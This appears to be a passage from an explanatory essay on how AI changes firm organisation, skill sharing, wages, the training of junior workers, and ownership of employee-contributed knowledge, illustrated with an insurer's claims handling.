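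Whether it should do so depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs all the assets together. Local autonomy α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager could get 20% of the value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It may still be better below that threshold.

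Headquarters also has to be able to process what it receives. With *N* managers and the capacity to coordinate only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

Suppose an insurer has ten offices and the same 20% autonomy. If its headquarters can keep track of two offices, central decisions are better only when coordination makes effort more than 6.2 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, the threshold falls to 1.24 times. AI therefore favours central decisions in two ways, by making local knowledge transferable and by helping headquarters use it.

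The evidence so far is suggestive at best. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and give out free samples. Walmart moved stocking decisions from its shops to central managers. The market share of the four largest American retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. But most of this happened before modern AI, and market share doesn't measure who makes decisions inside a firm. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

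Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also discuss several forces that favour local or human decisions. People may stay better at rare cases and at reading faces. Some decisions can't wait for a distant computer, such as those of a Mars rover, whose signals take minutes to reach Earth. Laws can require a human decision or limit how much data a company pools, and people may prefer a human judge. Local decisions can also work better in turbulent times. They expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

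Knowledge can also move outwards from headquarters, which they mention but consider less important. This deserves attention in the case of skill files, because the Leeds office could load headquarters' best procedures and then decide its own claims. A small insurer could also buy skills that once required a large legal department. Local knowledge needs replacing as contractors and prices change, and if headquarters makes the decisions and takes the credit, the Leeds manager has less reason to keep finding out which contractors do good work.

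### Sharing inside a firm, trading outside it

The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist when people could buy everything from one another. Finding suppliers, negotiating and enforcing contracts all cost money, and a firm avoids these costs by giving instructions instead. But larger organisations are harder to coordinate. According to an essay from Pathways AI, Coase argued that a firm's size reflects a balance between the costs of using the market and the costs of coordination.

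AI instances with the same owner have little reason to sell skills to one another. If the Leeds copy charged the Bristol copy for a rule about boilers, the payment would only move the insurer's money from one account to another. Sharing still has drawbacks, because contexts fill up and a bad lesson can spread to every copy. The insurer may therefore have some instances specialise in theft and others in floods. It might also use internal prices to allocate computing, which, unlike the rule about boilers, is rival.

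Ownership limits which instances share skills, even when they run on the same base model. Two copies of Claude that work for competing insurers could share what they learn in seconds, but their employers would forbid it. Pathways AI predicts that firms will merge what their own agents learn and hide it from everyone else. Patel's automated firm, in which millions of copies pool their knowledge, is an extreme version of this.

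Coase's argument can also help predict which skills firms will buy. Suppose that negotiating a licence and testing the skill costs £3,000. If the subsidence file costs £5,000 to license and £50,000 to develop, buying it is cheaper. The water-damage file takes only £760 of staff time to write, so negotiation and testing alone would cost more than writing it. This may be one reason the market for simple skill files is so small.

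Pathways AI argues that AI will make firms larger, mainly because large firms have more capital and data and can coordinate their agents internally. A company might buy a competitor for what the competitor's agents have learned, and value that knowledge more than its staff. But AI could also make it cheaper to find, test and license skills from outside. Coase's theory doesn't predict whether the cost of coordinating inside a firm or the cost of buying from outside will fall faster. Ownership has the clearest advantage when a seller can't describe the knowledge without giving it away (Arrow's problem). For a standard skill that a neutral company can test, buying may work just as well.

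### Wages when computing sets the price

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, another NBER chapter, asks what happens to wages if AI eventually becomes able to do all economically valuable work. The chapter calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI), and assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. In the long run, a worker's wage is then at most

price of computing × computing needed to do the same work.

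In the insurer's case, if £6,000 of computing can do a year of a handler's work, no employer will pay a person much more than £6,000 to do it. The wage stays above zero because employing a person frees chips for other uses. A handler could earn more by moving to work that takes more computing to replace.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People might keep some of the supplementary work, but the cost of automating it still limits their pay. As computing grows, labour's share of total income falls towards zero, and almost all income goes to the owners of computing.

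Total wages nevertheless end up no lower than before AGI. In the proof, a small group of workers could leave to run a miniature version of the old economy and produce what they used to produce. If that were more than their current wages, the economy could increase its output by moving them there, which contradicts the assumption that it already uses its workers efficiently.

This result is weaker than it sounds. It concerns workers' total income, so handlers could lose most of theirs while other workers gained. It also assumes that human skill and computing are the only scarce resources. The miniature economy would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid it for both. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of these resources.

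The speed of the change depends on what is scarce. If computing is scarce, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting for better methods, wages can drop suddenly when one arrives. Easily transferable skills make sudden drops more likely, because every instance can start using a new skill in the same week. The change slows again if there aren't enough chips to run those instances.

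The chapter cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. By these estimates, all the world's computers together could match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is little help in predicting what happens to insurance jobs, because an agent that settles claims doesn't need to simulate a brain, but it shows how far the chapter's distant future is from the present.

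The effects before then are harder to predict. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) warn that AI could make many people's expertise less valuable and a few people's more valuable. They also think it could let more people do work that once required rare qualifications, and they expect some of both effects.

### Fewer beginners, and later fewer experts

Firms traditionally give routine work to beginners, who learn from the experienced people around them. If AI does that work, beginners may have fewer places to learn. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that one in five American workers say AI now does tasks they once gave to a colleague or contractor.

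*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models how automating routine work can do long-term harm. In the model, each beginner works for one expert and later becomes as skilled as that expert. The best experts each teach several beginners, so good methods spread from one generation to the next. When AI takes over some routine tasks, each expert needs fewer beginners. Beginners who lose places with the best experts work for weaker ones, learn less and later teach less. Growth can therefore slow even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same.

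If automation removes a share *s* of the beginners' places with each expert, output after *t* periods, relative to an economy without the change, is

*G* × (1 − *s*)^(θ*t*).

*G* is the immediate gain, and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. In Ide's numerical example, *s* is 29%, θ is 0.5 and *G* is 1.68, so output is 68% higher at first. It is 19% higher after two periods and very slightly lower after three. If a period is ten years, as the discount rate suggests, the economy is worse off after about 30 years.

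These numbers only illustrate the mechanism. A September 2025 version of the paper estimated a much smaller loss, of 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points of annual growth. At the top of that range, output after 30 years would still be about 10% lower than otherwise, before counting any immediate gain.

Beginners would prevent some of the loss if they could pay top experts to teach them. However, most have little money, and they can't borrow against skills that a lender can't verify or repossess. They offer their labour instead, and automation makes that labour less valuable. But if AI lets each expert supervise many more projects, the best experts might take on more beginners in total, which would speed up growth.

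The evidence on jobs is mixed. Ide cites one study in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% compared with other firms, and another that found a 16% relative decline in early-career employment in the most exposed occupations. A Danish study found little effect on earnings. There is hardly any direct evidence on the most important part of the argument, which is whether beginners are moving to weaker mentors.

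The model also assumes that expertise passes only between people who work together, and transferable skills challenge this. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support assistant that learned from successful workers' conversations. When more than 5,000 workers got access to it, productivity rose by 15% on average, and the least experienced gained the most. AI can evidently pass on some of what beginners once learned from colleagues.

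People can work better with an assistant without becoming experts, though. The insurer still needs people who can tell whether an unusual claim should have been refused, partly because it needs their verdicts to teach its AI instances anything new. If it stops hiring junior handlers, it may save money for fifteen years and then have nobody left who can check the AI's work.

### Who owns what an employee taught the system

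Much of what an AI instance learns at work comes from employees. Suppose an insurer's handler in Leeds corrects an assistant's letter to a customer in financial hardship. The insurer logs the correction and turns it into an approved example. It might then train an adapter on the example, and a newer assistant on the adapter's outputs. Ekelhart and colleagues call this expertise capture. When the handler leaves, they still know how to write the letter, but they lose access to the assistant they helped to teach, while the insurer keeps it and its successors.

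The insurer can easily delete or hand over the original correction if it recorded who wrote it. It can delete an adapter only along with what everyone else contributed to it. Deleting the source may not affect the newer assistant. Any agreement about ownership therefore has to be made before the contribution becomes inseparable. Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording the origin of each contribution when it is made and agreeing on a procedure for when someone leaves. They don't settle who should own the result, because client information and other people's work often mix with the employee's judgement.

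Workers become less willing to share records of their work when they learn that employers can train AI on them. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers and showed some of them a video explaining how this is done. Those workers said they would be less willing to document what they do. In an experiment in a later draft, 41% of people who had seen such a video turned down $10 for the use of their survey answers, compared with 25% of those who hadn't, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*.

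Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, had professionals complete a simulated task and then decide whether an organisation could reuse their knowledge. When the users would be other people, 30 of 31 agreed, compared with 23 of 30 when the users would be AI systems. The sample was small, and even if most people agree, those who refuse might have the most valuable expertise.

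An insurer with many copies could afford to pay an expert handler to cooperate. If the handler asked for £50,000 to explain every exception, an insurer with 500 copies would pay only £100 more for each. Whether the handler can get that much depends on who else knows the same things.

In a survey by Cullen and colleagues, 70% of workers wanted the right to sell their own work data. Their economic model suggests that this right could backfire. Suppose two handlers know the same exceptions, and a record of those exceptions is worth £100,000 to the insurer. The insurer needs only one handler's record, so if one refuses to sell, it can buy from the other, and both handlers may end up with almost nothing. If they bargain together, the insurer gets no record unless it reaches a deal with both, and splitting the value evenly with the insurer would give the handlers £50,000 between them.

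Unions have already negotiated over related questions. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) cites the 2023 Writers Guild of America agreement, which prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers.

Joint bargaining is only as strong as the group's control over the skill. The insurer's handlers couldn't charge much for general rules about water damage, because a program can find those on the web or learn them from a competitor's decisions. They could charge much more for the exceptions that nobody outside the company knows, at least until the insurer records them.
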